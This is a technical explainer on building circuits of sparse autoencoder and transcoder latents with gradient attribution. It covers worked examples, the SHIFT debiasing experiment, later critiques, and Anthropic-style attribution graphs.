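# Circuits of sparse autoencoder latents built with gradient attribution

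## How one latent's activation is attributed to earlier latents

A transformer language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) by passing vectors through a stack of layers. Interpretability researchers use circuit analysis to find which internal parts of the model cause a particular prediction and how those parts affect one another. The result is a graph, called a circuit, whose nodes are parts of the model and whose edges are estimated influences between them. In the circuits described here, most nodes are *latents*, which are units that a small auxiliary network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns from the model's activations. The influences are estimated using gradients, the same kind of derivative used to train the model. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) presents the best-known version of this method.

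### Layers, latents and errors

A transformer carries a running vector, the residual stream, for every token position. Each layer has attention heads, which copy information from one position to another, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which applies a nonlinear function to each position separately. Both take their input from the residual stream and add their output back to it. The stream at any layer is therefore the token's embedding (its starting vector) plus the output of every head and every MLP in earlier layers, a sum that *SAGE* (Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) writes out in full. This matters for drawing graphs because a component in layer 2 can act on layer 5 both directly, through the vector it added, and indirectly, by changing what layers 3 and 4 compute.

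Researchers first built circuits from the model's own components, such as attention heads, MLPs and sometimes single neurons. These were hard to interpret because many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. In the preprint of *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) describe two neurons in the small model Pythia-70M that they could not interpret. One is active at the beginnings and ends of sentences, but more strongly on tokens with capital letters or numbers. The other responds positively to tokens that start with a capital letter and negatively to many other tokens whose common theme they could not work out. They count any single coordinate of an activation vector as a neuron, whether or not a nonlinearity comes before it. MLPs are also hard to analyze because an interpretable direction in an MLP's output usually combines a great many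 neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) avoid this problem by replacing the MLP with a sparse substitute called a transcoder.

An SAE offers different units. Given an activation vector x, it computes an activation for each latent i:

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

Here wᵢ is a learned direction that the SAE compares with x, b and cᵢ are learned offsets, and ReLU is the function that returns its input when positive and zero otherwise. Each latent also has an output direction vᵢ of length one. Adding up the output directions, weighted by the activations, rebuilds x approximately, and an error vector ε makes up the difference:

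x = Σ fᵢvᵢ + b + ε

Training penalises both the size of ε and the total activation of the latents, so most latents are zero on any given token. Marks and colleagues trained one SAE for the embeddings of Pythia-70M and three for each of its six layers (attention output, MLP output, residual stream), each with 64 latents per activation dimension. For the larger Gemma-2-2B they used Gemma Scope, a public suite of SAEs whose latents have a slightly different threshold function.

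The equation for x is exact because ε is whatever the latents miss. In the Pythia SAEs, ε holds between 1% and 17% of the variance according to the preprint's layer-by-layer tables, though the preprint's text gives the maximum as 15%. Leaving ε out would change what the model computes, so the method keeps it in the graph as an error node. An error node is a whole vector with no interpretation, whereas a latent is one number with one direction.

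### Scoring a node

A circuit explains one number, the metric m. Suppose the clean input is "The teacher" and the patch input is "The teachers", and let m be the log-probability of "are" minus the log-probability of "is". Write a for a node's value on the clean input and a′ for its value on the patch input. The node's *indirect effect* is the change in m when the experimenter runs the clean input, overwrites a with a′, and lets the model recompute everything after it:

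IE(a) = m(clean input, with a set to a′) − m(clean input)

Each such measurement requires a separate forward pass, and there are too many nodes to measure each one this way. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron nodes in DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

Attribution patching swaps the measurement for a straight-line estimate:

IE(a) ≈ ∂m/∂a · (a′ − a)

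with the derivative evaluated on the clean input. A forward pass on each of the two inputs yields a and a′ for all nodes, and one backward pass yields all the derivatives, so three passes score every node in the model. For a latent the chain rule turns the derivative into ∂m/∂x · vᵢ. The score is then a product of two fairly intuitive quantities: how well the latent's output direction lines up with the direction in which the metric rises, and how much the latent's activation differs between the two inputs. For an error node the same formula multiplies two whole vectors and still returns one number.

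The linear approximation behind gradient attribution can be misleading. Kramár and colleagues, who worked with neurons and attention components rather than SAE latents, describe two ways in which attribution patching misses nodes that matter. The first occurs when the clean input puts a nonlinearity in a flat region and the patch input would move it out. The gradient is then close to zero, so the estimate is too, whatever the true effect. This often happens with queries and keys, the vectors whose match determines how strongly an attention head weights each position. The second occurs when a node's direct effect and its effect through later layers nearly cancel. A small error in either one can then shrink the estimated total to a tiny fraction of the real one.

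Their corrected version, AtP\*, has a fix for each problem. For queries and keys, it recomputes the attention weights exactly and applies the gradient only from that point on, which takes less compute than two forward passes. To address cancellation, it runs one extra backward pass per layer, each with the gradient through that layer set to zero, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. Kramár and colleagues also treat the scores as a first filter, after which the researcher patches the top-ranked nodes directly and discards the false positives.

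Marks and colleagues took another route, integrated gradients, because attribution patching underestimated effects in the first MLP and the early residual stream. Instead of one derivative at the clean value, this method averages the derivative over points on the line between the two values:

IE(a) ≈ (a′ − a) · average of ∂m/∂a at the points αa + (1 − α)a′

The method uses ten points, α = 0, 0.1, ..., 0.9. The 2024 preprint prints the sum over these points without dividing by ten. Taken literally, that formula would make every score ten times too large. The ranking of the nodes would stay the same, but any fixed threshold would have a different effect. The 2025 version correctly prints the average.

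The better estimate takes more computation. Moving a node along its line changes the value of everything downstream, so the program can step nodes together only if none of them depends on another, as with the latents of one SAE. The number of gradient evaluations therefore grows with the number of steps times the depth of the computation graph. Pythia-70M has 19 SAE sites, so a program that handled them one after another, with 10 steps each, would need 190 gradient evaluations where attribution patching needs one. Venhoff and colleagues reduce the computation by averaging only two gradients, one from the clean input and one from the patch input. Citing earlier work, they report that this does about as well when the two inputs differ only in some small, causally specific respect.

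Sometimes no natural patch input exists. For example, a researcher may want to know why a model predicted "to" at one spot in a web page, but have no matching page that differs only in the relevant fact. Marks and colleagues then replace a′ with zero. The indirect effect becomes the change in the metric from setting the node to zero, and attribution patching estimates it as −∂m/∂a · a. Integrated gradients likewise uses points running from the node's actual value to zero. A latent that is inactive on the input therefore scores zero.

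### Scoring an edge

Node scores identify the latents that matter for the metric. To say how one latent's activation comes from another's, the method needs a score for the connection between an upstream node u and a downstream node d. Two first-order steps give it. Setting u to u′ shifts d by roughly ∂d/∂u · (u′ − u). A shift in d moves the metric by roughly ∂m/∂d times the shift. Multiplied together:

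edge score = ∂m/∂d · ∂d/∂u · (u′ − u)

So the score has the same units as a node score. It estimates how much of the metric's change passes from u through d.

When both nodes are latents, the middle factor ∂d/∂u depends on whether d is active on the clean input. If d is active, its ReLU has slope one and ∂d/∂u = w · Jv, where v is the output direction of u, w is the direction that d's encoder compares with its input, and J is the matrix of derivatives that carries a small change at u's site forward to d's site. If d is inactive, the slope is zero, and so are all the edges into d. For example, a latent for plural nouns may be inactive on the clean input "The teacher" and active on the paired input "The teachers". Its node score can be large, since its activation changes and the metric is sensitive to it, but all its incoming edges are zero.

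The residual stream makes a further correction necessary. Between the residual stream after one layer and the residual stream after the next sit an attention block and an MLP, with latents and error nodes of their own. The full derivative ∂d/∂u from the first stream to the second includes the routes through those intermediate nodes. The graph already shows these routes as chains of shorter edges, and counting them again in the edge from u to d would exaggerate the direct connection. The 2024 preprint removes them by subtraction. For each intermediate node k it takes away the product of the derivative from u to k and the derivative from k to d:

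direct edge = ∂m/∂d · (∂d/∂u − Σₖ ∂d/∂k · ∂k/∂u) · (u′ − u)

The plain formula applies to edges from the residual stream to an attention or MLP node in the same layer, and to edges from such a node to the next residual stream, because no other node lies between their endpoints.

In the 2025 version, Marks and colleagues define the weight of every edge in the same way, as the effect of setting u to u′ while every intermediate node stays at its clean value. The program gets the matching derivative by treating those nodes as constants during the backward pass. With one layer of intermediate nodes, this method agrees with subtracting products of full derivatives. Pythia meets this condition because its attention and MLP blocks run in parallel, so neither feeds the other within a layer. In a model where attention feeds the MLP of the same layer, the subtraction would remove the route from u through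 attention and then the MLP twice, once for each intermediate node. Holding the nodes constant avoids this. It also simplifies the direct edge between neighbouring residual streams, because J becomes the identity. As long as d is active, ∂d/∂u is then w · v, which depends on the two SAEs' weights and not on the input.

Both versions of the edge formula use gradients at the clean input only, even though the same papers average gradients over a ten-step path for the nodes.

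### A worked example

Let d = ReLU(0.6u − 0.9), and suppose u affects the metric only through d, with the metric rising by 0.5 for each unit of d. Let u go from 2 on the clean input to 0 on the patch input. On the clean input, d is 0.6 × 2 − 0.9 = 0.3, so the latent is active and the slope of d with respect to u is 0.6. The first-order score is 0.5 × 0.6 × (0 − 2) = −0.6.

Suppose that part of that slope runs through an intermediate latent k, which rises by 0.4 for each unit of u and raises d by 0.5 for each unit of k. The indirect path accounts for 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 of the slope, which leaves 0.4 for the direct edge. The score of the direct edge is then 0.5 × 0.4 × (−2) = −0.4, and the remaining −0.2 appears in the graph on the path from u to k to d.

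The true effect is much smaller than either number. When u falls to 0, the input to the ReLU falls to −0.9, but d falls only from 0.3 to 0, so the metric changes by 0.5 × (−0.3) = −0.15. The linear estimate is based on d falling by 1.2, to −0.9, but a ReLU latent can't be negative. The direct edge's estimate of −0.4 is too large in magnitude for the same reason. With k held fixed, a slope of 0.4 is still enough to bring d to 0, so the exact direct effect is also −0.15.

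Averaging the slope over the path removes most of this error. The latent is active only while u is above 1.5, which is the first quarter of the path from 2 to 0. The average slope is therefore a quarter of 0.6, or 0.15, and the exact path average gives 0.5 × 0.15 × (−2) = −0.15, the true value. The ten-step version evaluates the slope at u = 0, 0.2, 0.4, ..., 1.8. Only 1.6 and 1.8 are above 1.5, so the average slope is 0.12 and the estimate is −0.12. A grid that included the clean end instead of the patch end would have three active points and give −0.18. The two-gradient compromise averages 0.6 and 0, which gives −0.30.

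When the example is reversed, the first-order score errs in the other direction. With u = 0 as the clean value and u = 2 as the patch value, the slope on the clean input is zero, so the estimated effect is zero, while the true effect is +0.15. This is the simplest case of attribution patching failing on a flat stretch. The edge formulas have the same problem because they use only clean gradients.

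### From scores to a graph

A circuit summarises many inputs, so the scores have to be averaged over them. Marks and colleagues do this in two ways, depending on the data. In data built from a template, such as sentences of the form "The athlete that the managers like", the fourth token plays the same role in every example. They therefore treat the same latent at two token positions as two separate nodes and average each node's score over the examples. In ordinary text, positions don't correspond across examples, so Marks and colleagues add up a latent's scores over all positions in each example before averaging over examples, and the latent appears in the graph once. They handle edges the same way.

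Two thresholds turn the averaged scores into a graph. A node stays if the absolute value of its score exceeds the node threshold, and an edge between the remaining nodes stays if its absolute score exceeds the edge threshold. Marks and colleagues chose these values by hand, so that people could still label every node. For agreement across a relative clause in Pythia-70M, they used 0.1 for nodes and 0.01 for edges, and for simple agreement they used 0.2 and 0.02. Filtering the nodes first also saves computation, because one backward pass from a downstream latent scores all the edges into it, and fewer downstream nodes require fewer passes.

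The order of averaging and taking absolute values affects which latents stay in the graph. Marks and colleagues average the signed scores, then compare the absolute value of the average with the threshold. Their graph therefore omits a latent that raises the metric on half of the examples and lowers it by the same amount on the other half. Kramár and colleagues take absolute values first to avoid such cancellation and would keep that latent, but their score no longer shows whether a node raises or lowers the metric.

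### Getting the gradients out of the model

Automatic differentiation software such as PyTorch returns derivatives only for quantities used in the computation, and an ordinary forward pass doesn't use latents. Marks and colleagues therefore insert the SAE into the forward pass by computing the latents and the error at each site, then replacing x with Σ fᵢvᵢ + b + ε. This sum equals x numerically, so the model's output stays the same, but the metric is now computed through the latents and the error.

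The spliced vector is x̂ + ε, where x̂ = Σ fᵢvᵢ + b is the reconstruction and ε = x − x̂ is the error. If gradients flow through both terms, every latent gets a gradient of zero, because a change to any latent changes x̂ and ε by equal and opposite amounts. Applying a stop-gradient to ε fixes this by making the backward pass treat the error as a constant, so the derivative with respect to each latent is correct.

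But freezing ε also blocks part of the gradient to nodes further upstream. That gradient must pass through this site, and with ε frozen it can only flow back through the SAE's encoder, which omits everything the error carries. Marks and colleagues therefore override the backward pass here and copy the gradient at the spliced vector directly to the original x. Since the two vectors are equal, this gives the exact gradient of the unmodified model. They also mention, but do not use, the option of computing ∂m/∂x in the unmodified model and multiplying by vᵢ to get the gradient for each latent.

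When the downstream node d of an edge is an error node, d is a vector, and ∂d/∂u is a matrix with one row for each dimension of d. Computing this matrix takes one backward pass per row, or 512 for a single error node in Pythia-70M. The edge score requires only the product ∂m/∂d · ∂d/∂u, which the program can compute in two backward passes. The first gives ∂m/∂d, which the program freezes as a constant vector A. The second starts from the scalar A · d. Because A is constant, the derivative of A · d with respect to u equals A · ∂d/∂u, which is the required product.

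### The ARENA exercises

Readers can learn to build these computations with the course materials of ARENA, a training programme for AI alignment research. In October 2024 ARENA greatly expanded its exercises on sparse autoencoders, and one of the five parts covers SAE circuits. Students first calculate gradients between SAE latents, then interpret transcoders, which the course recommends because they make circuit analysis much easier. The exercises are online notebooks with worked solutions. A later announcement, *New ARENA material*, describes a new set of exercises on attribution graphs that takes one or two days. Students can build the graphs from scratch, including the pruning step that makes them small enough to read, and can also use circuit-tracer, a software library that builds them.

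## The case for SAE latents as the parts of a circuit

The scoring method works on attention heads, neurons or SAE latents, so the choice between them needs a separate justification. In their conference talk, Marks and colleagues set the goal of a circuit whose every node is "human-interpretable and editable". Attention heads and whole MLPs are too coarse for that, because each has several unrelated functions and removing it removes them all. Finer methods such as linear probes (simple classifiers that read one concept off the activations) find only concepts that a researcher has already thought of and collected labelled examples for. An SAE learns its directions from ordinary text without labels, so its latents can include concepts that nobody thought to look for. Latents are also narrow enough to edit one at a time. For example, a researcher can delete a latent for words about women and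 keep one for words about nursing. The case for latents is strongest when a model behaves in a way its developers didn't expect, because nobody has labelled examples of the concepts involved.

### Subject-verb agreement

Marks and colleagues first tested this on grammar, with four types of sentence opening:

- simple: "The parents" (is/are)
- within a relative clause: "The athlete that the managers" (likes/like)
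- across a relative clause: "The athlete that the managers like" (do/does)
- across a prepositional phrase: "The secretaries near the cars" (has/have)

Each opening has a partner that differs only in whether the subject is singular or plural, and the metric compares the two verb forms. To test a circuit C, they set every node outside it to its average value at that token position and measured how much of the model's performance survived:

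faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m(M) is the average metric for the full model and m(∅) is the average metric with every node set to its average. A score of 1 means the circuit alone does as well as the full model, and a score of 0 means it does no better than a model that has information about the task but none about the particular sentence.

On sentences held out from the circuit search, fewer than 100 nodes recovered most of Pythia-70M's performance, while a circuit of neurons needed about 1,500 to recover half. For Gemma-2-2B the figures were about 500 nodes and 50,000 neurons. The reverse test, completeness, measures performance when the circuit is ablated and everything else is kept. Ablating a few nodes eliminated performance on the task, while it took hundreds of neurons in Pythia and thousands in Gemma.

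These comparisons make the latents look somewhat better than they are. Some of the nodes are error nodes, each a whole vector, and Marks and colleagues call the comparison with single neurons unfair and add runs without error nodes. Later work also found that a different choice of neurons closes the gap. The faithfulness test also leaves out the start of the circuit, which is everything before layer 2 in the 2024 preprint and the first third in the final version. Early nodes mostly respond to particular words, and the held-out sentences contain different words, so there was no reason to expect those nodes to carry over.

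Marks and colleagues asked people to rate the readability of units of Pythia from 0 to 100. The raters saw the tokens on which a unit was most active, some example passages, and the output tokens whose probabilities changed most when the unit was ablated. Random neurons averaged 32.6 and random latents 52.8. The 30 latents with the largest effects scored 62.3 for agreement across a relative clause and 81.5 for the biography classifier described below. Neurons picked in the same way scored 30.2 and 36.0, about the same as random neurons.

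The raters were machine learning researchers interested in AI safety who came from ARENA's Slack channel, so they were not typical readers. They also tended to label latents by topic and miss their grammatical roles, which is a problem for a study of grammar. The ratings measure how clear a unit seemed to a rater. Testing whether the rater's description predicts when the unit is active would provide stronger evidence.

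### Inside the relative-clause circuit

In a sentence that begins "The girls that the assistants hate", the next verb has to agree with "girls", although "assistants" is nearer. The circuit that Marks and colleagues labelled for such sentences in Pythia has 86 nodes, of which 69 are latents and 17 are error nodes.

Most of the latents, 48 of them, are active at the subject and detect its number. According to the labels in the talk, early latents respond to particular words such as "boys" or "mothers", and later ones to broader classes such as plural professions or animate plural nouns. From there the circuit has two pathways. One runs to latents that promote matching verb forms wherever the verb comes, and the other carries the number across the clause. A group of five latents marks the boundaries of the phrase, and some of these respond to "that" and similar words. At the clause's last token,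 "hate", attention brings in the subject's number from earlier in the sentence, and a group of 16 latents then promotes singular or plural verbs.

Gemma's circuit has 223 nodes and the same two pathways. It also has latents that track whether a noun phrase is singular or plural and stay active on every token until the phrase ends.

The graphs also let researchers find similarities between tasks that they could not see from the model's outputs. In Pythia, the circuits for relative clauses and prepositional phrases share over 85% of their latents, so the model processes "that the managers like" and "near the cars" in largely the same way.

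But both labelled circuits have a faithfulness of only 0.21, so they account for about a fifth of the model's performance. The claim that fewer than 100 nodes recover most of the performance is based on an average over the four sentence types, and this type evidently falls well short of that average at 86 nodes. Nobody has fully labelled the larger circuits that do recover most of the performance on this task.

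### SHIFT: editing a classifier by hand

If people can interpret latents, they should be able to use those interpretations. Marks and colleagues tested this with SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming), a procedure that removes a classifier's reliance on a signal its developers didn't intend it to use.

They used Bias in Bios, a dataset of professional biographies, to train a linear classifier on Pythia's activations to tell professors from nurses. All the professors in the training set were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the label perfectly. On a balanced test set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses, the classifier's answers matched profession 61.9% of the time and gender 87.4% of the time, which shows that it had mostly learned gender.

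SHIFT starts by computing a circuit for the classifier's accuracy on the biased training data, using the version of the method that sets nodes to zero. For Pythia, the circuit contained 67 latents. The researchers looked at text that activated each latent, judged whether the latent was related to profession, and rejected 55. For example, they rejected a latent that was active on female-related words in biographies of women and promoted words like "husband" and "née", but kept one that was active on "RN" and "nurse". They then set the 55 rejected latents to zero inside the model. As an optional last step, they retrained the linear classifier on the same biased biographies. They never used labels that separate gender from profession.

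Marks and colleagues' results on the balanced set are below, in per cent. For gender, the target is 50 because that is chance. "Worst" is the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups.

| Method | Profession: Pythia | Profession: Gemma | Gender: Pythia | Gender: Gemma | Worst: Pythia | Worst: Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 67.7 | 87.4 | 81.9 | 24.4 | 18.2 |
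| Random latents removed | 61.8 | 67.3 | 87.5 | 82.3 | 24.4 | 18.0 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 76.0 | 54.0 | 51.5 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1 | 95.0 | 52.0 | 52.4 | 89.0 | 92.9 |
| Keyword classifier | 83.3 | 90.2 | 60.1 | 50.1 | 67.7 | 86.7 |
| Neurons chosen with labels | 75.5 | 65.1 | 73.2 | 84.3 | 41.5 | 5.6 |
| Latents chosen with labels | 88.5 | 80.8 | 54.3 | 53.7 | 62.9 | 56.7 |
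| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 95.0 | 49.4 | 50.6 | 91.9 | 93.1 |

With retraining, SHIFT performs almost as well as a classifier trained on balanced data from the start. Removing the same number of random latents has no effect, so the choice of latents matters. Latents chosen by human judgement work about as well as those chosen by an automatic method that uses the gender labels to find the most harmful ones.

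Marks and colleagues had planned to run SHIFT on neurons too, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. Instead they used the balanced labels to pick which neurons to remove, an advantage SHIFT doesn't have. The neurons that encoded gender also encoded profession, and this method still did much worse than SHIFT. In Gemma, it did worse than leaving the classifier unchanged.

The keyword classifier is the most serious competitor to SHIFT in the table. Its only inputs are the similarities between a biography's representation and those of 20 words such as "hospital" and "tenure". In Gemma it easily beats SHIFT without retraining, but not SHIFT with retraining. However, the researcher must list the relevant concepts in advance, whereas with SHIFT people only have to recognise irrelevant ones when they see them.

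### Later tests of SHIFT

A follow-up post, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, argues that this task is too easy to validate the method. Removing only the 10 rejected latents at Pythia's embedding layer, which represents individual tokens without context, gives 85.6% accuracy and 72.3% for the worst group, nearly as good as removing all 55. Removing only the other 45 gives 84% and 58.5%. Training an ordinary probe without SAEs, on the biased biographies with pronouns and gendered titles deleted, gives 93.7% and 89.2%, matching SHIFT with retraining.

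That last result comes from a probe on layer 1. On layer 4, where the original classifier was, word deletion reaches only 86.5%. Still, someone who knows that gender is the problem can evidently fix it with a word list. A reply to the post accepts this but argues that SHIFT can still reveal a spurious correlation nobody had noticed. I think that is the right defence, but the biographies experiment doesn't test it, because the researchers built the gender correlation into the data themselves.

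Other researchers have turned SHIFT into a measure of SAE quality. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, replaced the human judge with a language model and added a dataset of Amazon reviews. Their score is the share of the possible improvement that ablation achieves:

S = (A_abl − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base)

The three accuracies are for the biased classifier after ablation, the same classifier before ablation, and a classifier trained directly on the intended concept. The original Pythia result before retraining would score (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or about 0.86. Karvonen and colleagues found that a single SAE of a newer type could do well, whereas the original experiment used SAEs throughout the model. They also tried selecting latents with a probe trained on the unwanted signal, a method that needs no judge.

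*SAEBench* (2025), a widely used suite of SAE tests, adopted this judge-free version as its Spurious Correlation Removal score. Dropping the judge makes the test fast, but it also removes the step that made SHIFT interesting, in which someone reads the latents and spots a problem without labels for it.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) found that the score can fall as an SAE trains. It declined over training with 500 latents ablated, and for two of four SAEs with 10 ablated. On synthetic data, where the true directions are known, ablating many latents made the score correlate negatively with SAE quality. Chanin concludes that nobody should use it to evaluate SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues had seen scores rise during training on average, but they ablated up to 50 latents and trained for about 200 million tokens, compared with 1.5 billion in Chanin's longest runs.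 The original debiasing result still stands, but success at this kind of debiasing is poor evidence that an SAE has found the right latents.

### Thousands of circuits without a chosen behaviour

Researchers picked both the agreement and biography tasks. To look for behaviours nobody had picked, Marks and colleagues built a nearly automatic pipeline for Pythia-70M. It collects tokens from a large text corpus that the model predicts correctly and with confidence (a probability above about 90% in some runs and 74% in others). It skips cases where the same pair of tokens appeared earlier in the passage, since simple copying would otherwise crowd out other behaviours. It represents each remaining example as a vector built from the model's activations, its latents' effects or its gradients, and groups similar vectors with a clustering algorithm. It then computes one circuit per cluster, using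 the negative log-probability of the correct next token as the metric.

This produced thousands of circuits. In one cluster, the model continues numbered lists, such as "Step 1", "Step 2", "Step 3", "Step". Its circuit combines latents that detect a repeated pattern and retrieve the earlier "3" with latents that map a number to its successor. Another cluster contains predictions of "to" before a verb. The circuit for this seemingly single behaviour has two separate mechanisms, one for phrases like "They were excited to" and one for phrases like "They asked us to".

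These are good examples of what the authors hoped for, but they are hand-picked. The circuits in the public browser have no labels, and Marks and colleagues call evaluating the clusters and circuits "an important open problem". The pipeline shows that computing circuits scales, but understanding them may not, since a person still has to read the latents.

### What it costs

Computing a circuit requires a trained SAE for every component in the graph. Even Pythia-70M, which is tiny by current standards, needed 19 SAEs, each trained on about 2 billion tokens. According to the preprint, this training is the main bottleneck for larger models. But it only has to be done once per model, and public suites such as Gemma Scope already provide SAEs for some models.

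In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) report using 250 GPU-hours, on a machine with four A40 GPUs, for their experiments on Gemma-2-2B with ready-made SAEs on the MLP outputs. Computing the circuits for all prompts and generated tokens took 10 of those hours. Steering, which means changing latents and regenerating the text to see the effect, took nearly all the rest, about 240 GPU-hours.

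The paper tests whether the model chooses a later word in advance and writes towards it. It counts a latent as planning if the latent's output direction promotes a future token and if suppressing the latent changes the next token, changes at least one token in between, and removes the future token from the output. Testing every latent at every position this way would be impractical, so the paper uses circuits as a filter. For each next token, it keeps the smallest set of latents that recovers at least 60% of the model's prediction with all other latents set to zero. This leaves 20,000 to 30,000 candidates. The paper reports a 150-fold reduction from 4.2 million, but the factors it gives (26 layers, 16,000 latents and 100 tokens) multiply to about 42 million, which makes the reduction more than a thousandfold.

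Nainani and colleagues found no planning in Gemma on a rhyming couplet where earlier work had found it in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Gemma's latents for the rhyme word "habit" affected the output only at the final step. They classed 13 of 60 programming tasks as planning and 11 as improvisation, and left the rest unclassified.

This use is rather different from the one Marks and colleagues had in mind. The later steps use the list of latents and don't need the edges between them. Nainani and colleagues inspected the circuit for "habit" by hand and found groups of latents for sounds and for compulsion ("had to grab"), but the circuit had about 26,000 latents, too many to label one by one as Marks and colleagues had done with their 86.

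## The case for other units: transcoders and neurons

A circuit of SAE latents still passes through the model's original MLPs, and Dunefsky and colleagues object that the gradients through those MLPs depend on the input. A latent's direction mixes many neurons, so the gradient from a latent before an MLP to one after it adds up many slopes, all taken at one input. On another input, other neurons are active and the gradient is different.

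An edge found by patching on one sentence describes only that sentence. Suppose it shows a latent for Polish surnames activating a latent after the MLP. It doesn't show whether English surnames would also activate the later latent, or whether there are sentences where the Polish-surname latent is active and the later one isn't. Averaging over many sentences, as Marks and colleagues do, gives a more general number but no longer describes any single sentence.

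### Splitting an edge in two

A transcoder looks like an SAE but has a different target. It takes the MLP's input x and learns to predict the MLP's output:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

Training penalises the squared distance between TC(x) and the MLP's true output, plus the total activation of the latents. The result is an MLP much wider than the original, with few units active at a time. Each latent i has an encoder direction eᵢ, which it compares with the MLP's input, and an output direction vᵢ, which it adds to the residual stream.

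Since the stream is a sum, latent i in one layer contributes the following to the input of latent j in a later layer, at the same token:

zᵢ · (vᵢ · eⱼ)

The activation zᵢ depends on the text, while the dot product vᵢ · eⱼ depends only on the trained weights. If the dot product is 0.3 and the Polish-surname latent has an activation of 4, it adds 1.2 to the later latent's input. A researcher can look up the dot product for an English-surname latent to see what it would add, without finding a sentence that contains an English surname. Whether the later latent becomes active also depends on its other inputs.

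Attention needs a second formula. When a head copies information from token s to token t, its contribution to latent j is

A · (W_OVᵀ eⱼ · xₛ)

where A is the weight the head gives to token s, W_OV is the fixed matrix it applies to what it copies, and xₛ is the residual stream at token s. The method takes A as given. A graph can therefore show that a surname reached the last token through a certain head, but not why the head attended to the surname. To build the graph, the program starts from one latent, keeps the largest contributions to it, and repeats the calculation for each of those.

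The same algebra can be used to find which tokens activate a latent directly, by taking the dot product of its encoder direction with every token's embedding. For one first-layer latent in GPT-2 small, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski".

Dunefsky and colleagues tested whether they could use such information to interpret a latent without reading any text that activates it. For one latent in the ninth layer, the graph showed a semicolon at the current token, with a surname, a year and an opening bracket before it. They guessed that the latent responds to semicolons in academic citations. When they then looked at the text, the top examples included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". I find this more convincing than most labelled circuits, because the text could have proved the guess wrong.

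Transcoder latents seem no worse than SAE latents. In a blind comparison of 50 random latents of each kind from Pythia-410M, the researchers could interpret 41 from the transcoder and 38 from the SAE. Transcoders also preserved the model's predictions as well as SAEs or better for a given number of active latents, though the researchers had tuned the learning rate only on transcoders.

### The greater-than task

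The main case study looks at how GPT-2 small continues "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", where it tends to predict a year after 37. Michael Hanna and colleagues had already traced this mechanism, finding that the MLP in layer 10 plays an important part and describing the neurons involved.

Dunefsky and colleagues ran the prompt with all 100 two-digit years. The layer-10 latents whose activations varied most respond to years in a certain range and promote the years that follow. They got their input from number latents in the first MLP, through one attention head in layer 9. The part of the formula that doesn't depend on the prompt also ranked number latents near the top, which is a good sign because only 100 of the vocabulary's more than 50,000 tokens are two-digit numbers.

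They then kept only the k most variable units in layer 10 and set the rest to zero. With fewer than 24 units, the latents did better than neurons. Adding the 24th latent made performance drop sharply because it promotes all years about equally, so the researchers also plotted the results without it. A handful of latents recovered most of the original performance, but even the whole transcoder didn't recover all of it. Removing that latent after seeing the result makes the transcoder look somewhat better than it should. The comparison also doesn't show how few neurons would be enough if the researchers chose them by their effect on the output instead of their variance.

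### Anthropic's attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) extended this method to whole models. It uses a cross-layer transcoder, in which each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. One latent can then replace a chain of similar latents in successive layers, which makes the graphs much simpler. The paper uses transcoders rather than SAEs so that latents can act on one another directly, with no original MLP in between.

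A replacement model substitutes the transcoder for every MLP. For an 18-layer model, the largest version had 10 million latents, and its most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. The test used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. Still, a replacement model that predicts a different token half the time is a poor basis for explaining the original.

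For any one prompt, therefore, Ameisen and colleagues correct the replacement. They add the transcoder's errors back in as constants, and freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation denominators (the numbers by which the model rescales its activations) at their values in the original model. The corrected version reproduces the original's activations and output exactly. The only remaining nonlinearity is each latent's own threshold. The edge from latent s to latent t is

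edge = aₛ · wₛₜ

where aₛ is the activation of s, and wₛₜ adds up all the linear routes from its output directions to the encoder direction of t, through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. One backward pass from t, with every nonlinearity held constant, gives the weights of all its incoming edges. The edges sum to the input of t before the threshold, with nothing left over.

The edges account exactly for how a latent got its input on this prompt, but they don't exactly predict what happens when someone removes a latent. In the earlier example, d = ReLU(0.6u − 0.9) with u = 2, the edge from u is 1.2. Setting u to zero lowers the input of d by 1.2 but its activation by only 0.3, so researchers still have to test interventions separately.

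For example, the model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, latents for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" feed latents that promote the letters D, A and G in the right positions, and these feed latents that promote "DAG". "National" has almost no influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly by changing where attention heads attend, which the graph doesn't show because the attention patterns are frozen.

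The full graphs can have millions of edges. Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes and reduces the explained behaviour by 20%, but it often leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. The researchers then group similar latents by hand, because no automatic method was good enough.

They also found a problem with the fixed part of the edge formula. Millions of latents share the residual stream, so two latents that are never active together can have a large weight between them that has no effect on the model's behavior. For a latent that promotes names of games, many of the largest fixed weights connected it to latents with no clear relation to games. Multiplying each weight by a measure of how often the two latents are active together removed many of these, but some connections then ranked high despite having tiny weights. So the input-independent description that Dunefsky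 and colleagues wanted still needs data about inputs, at least beyond narrow tasks.

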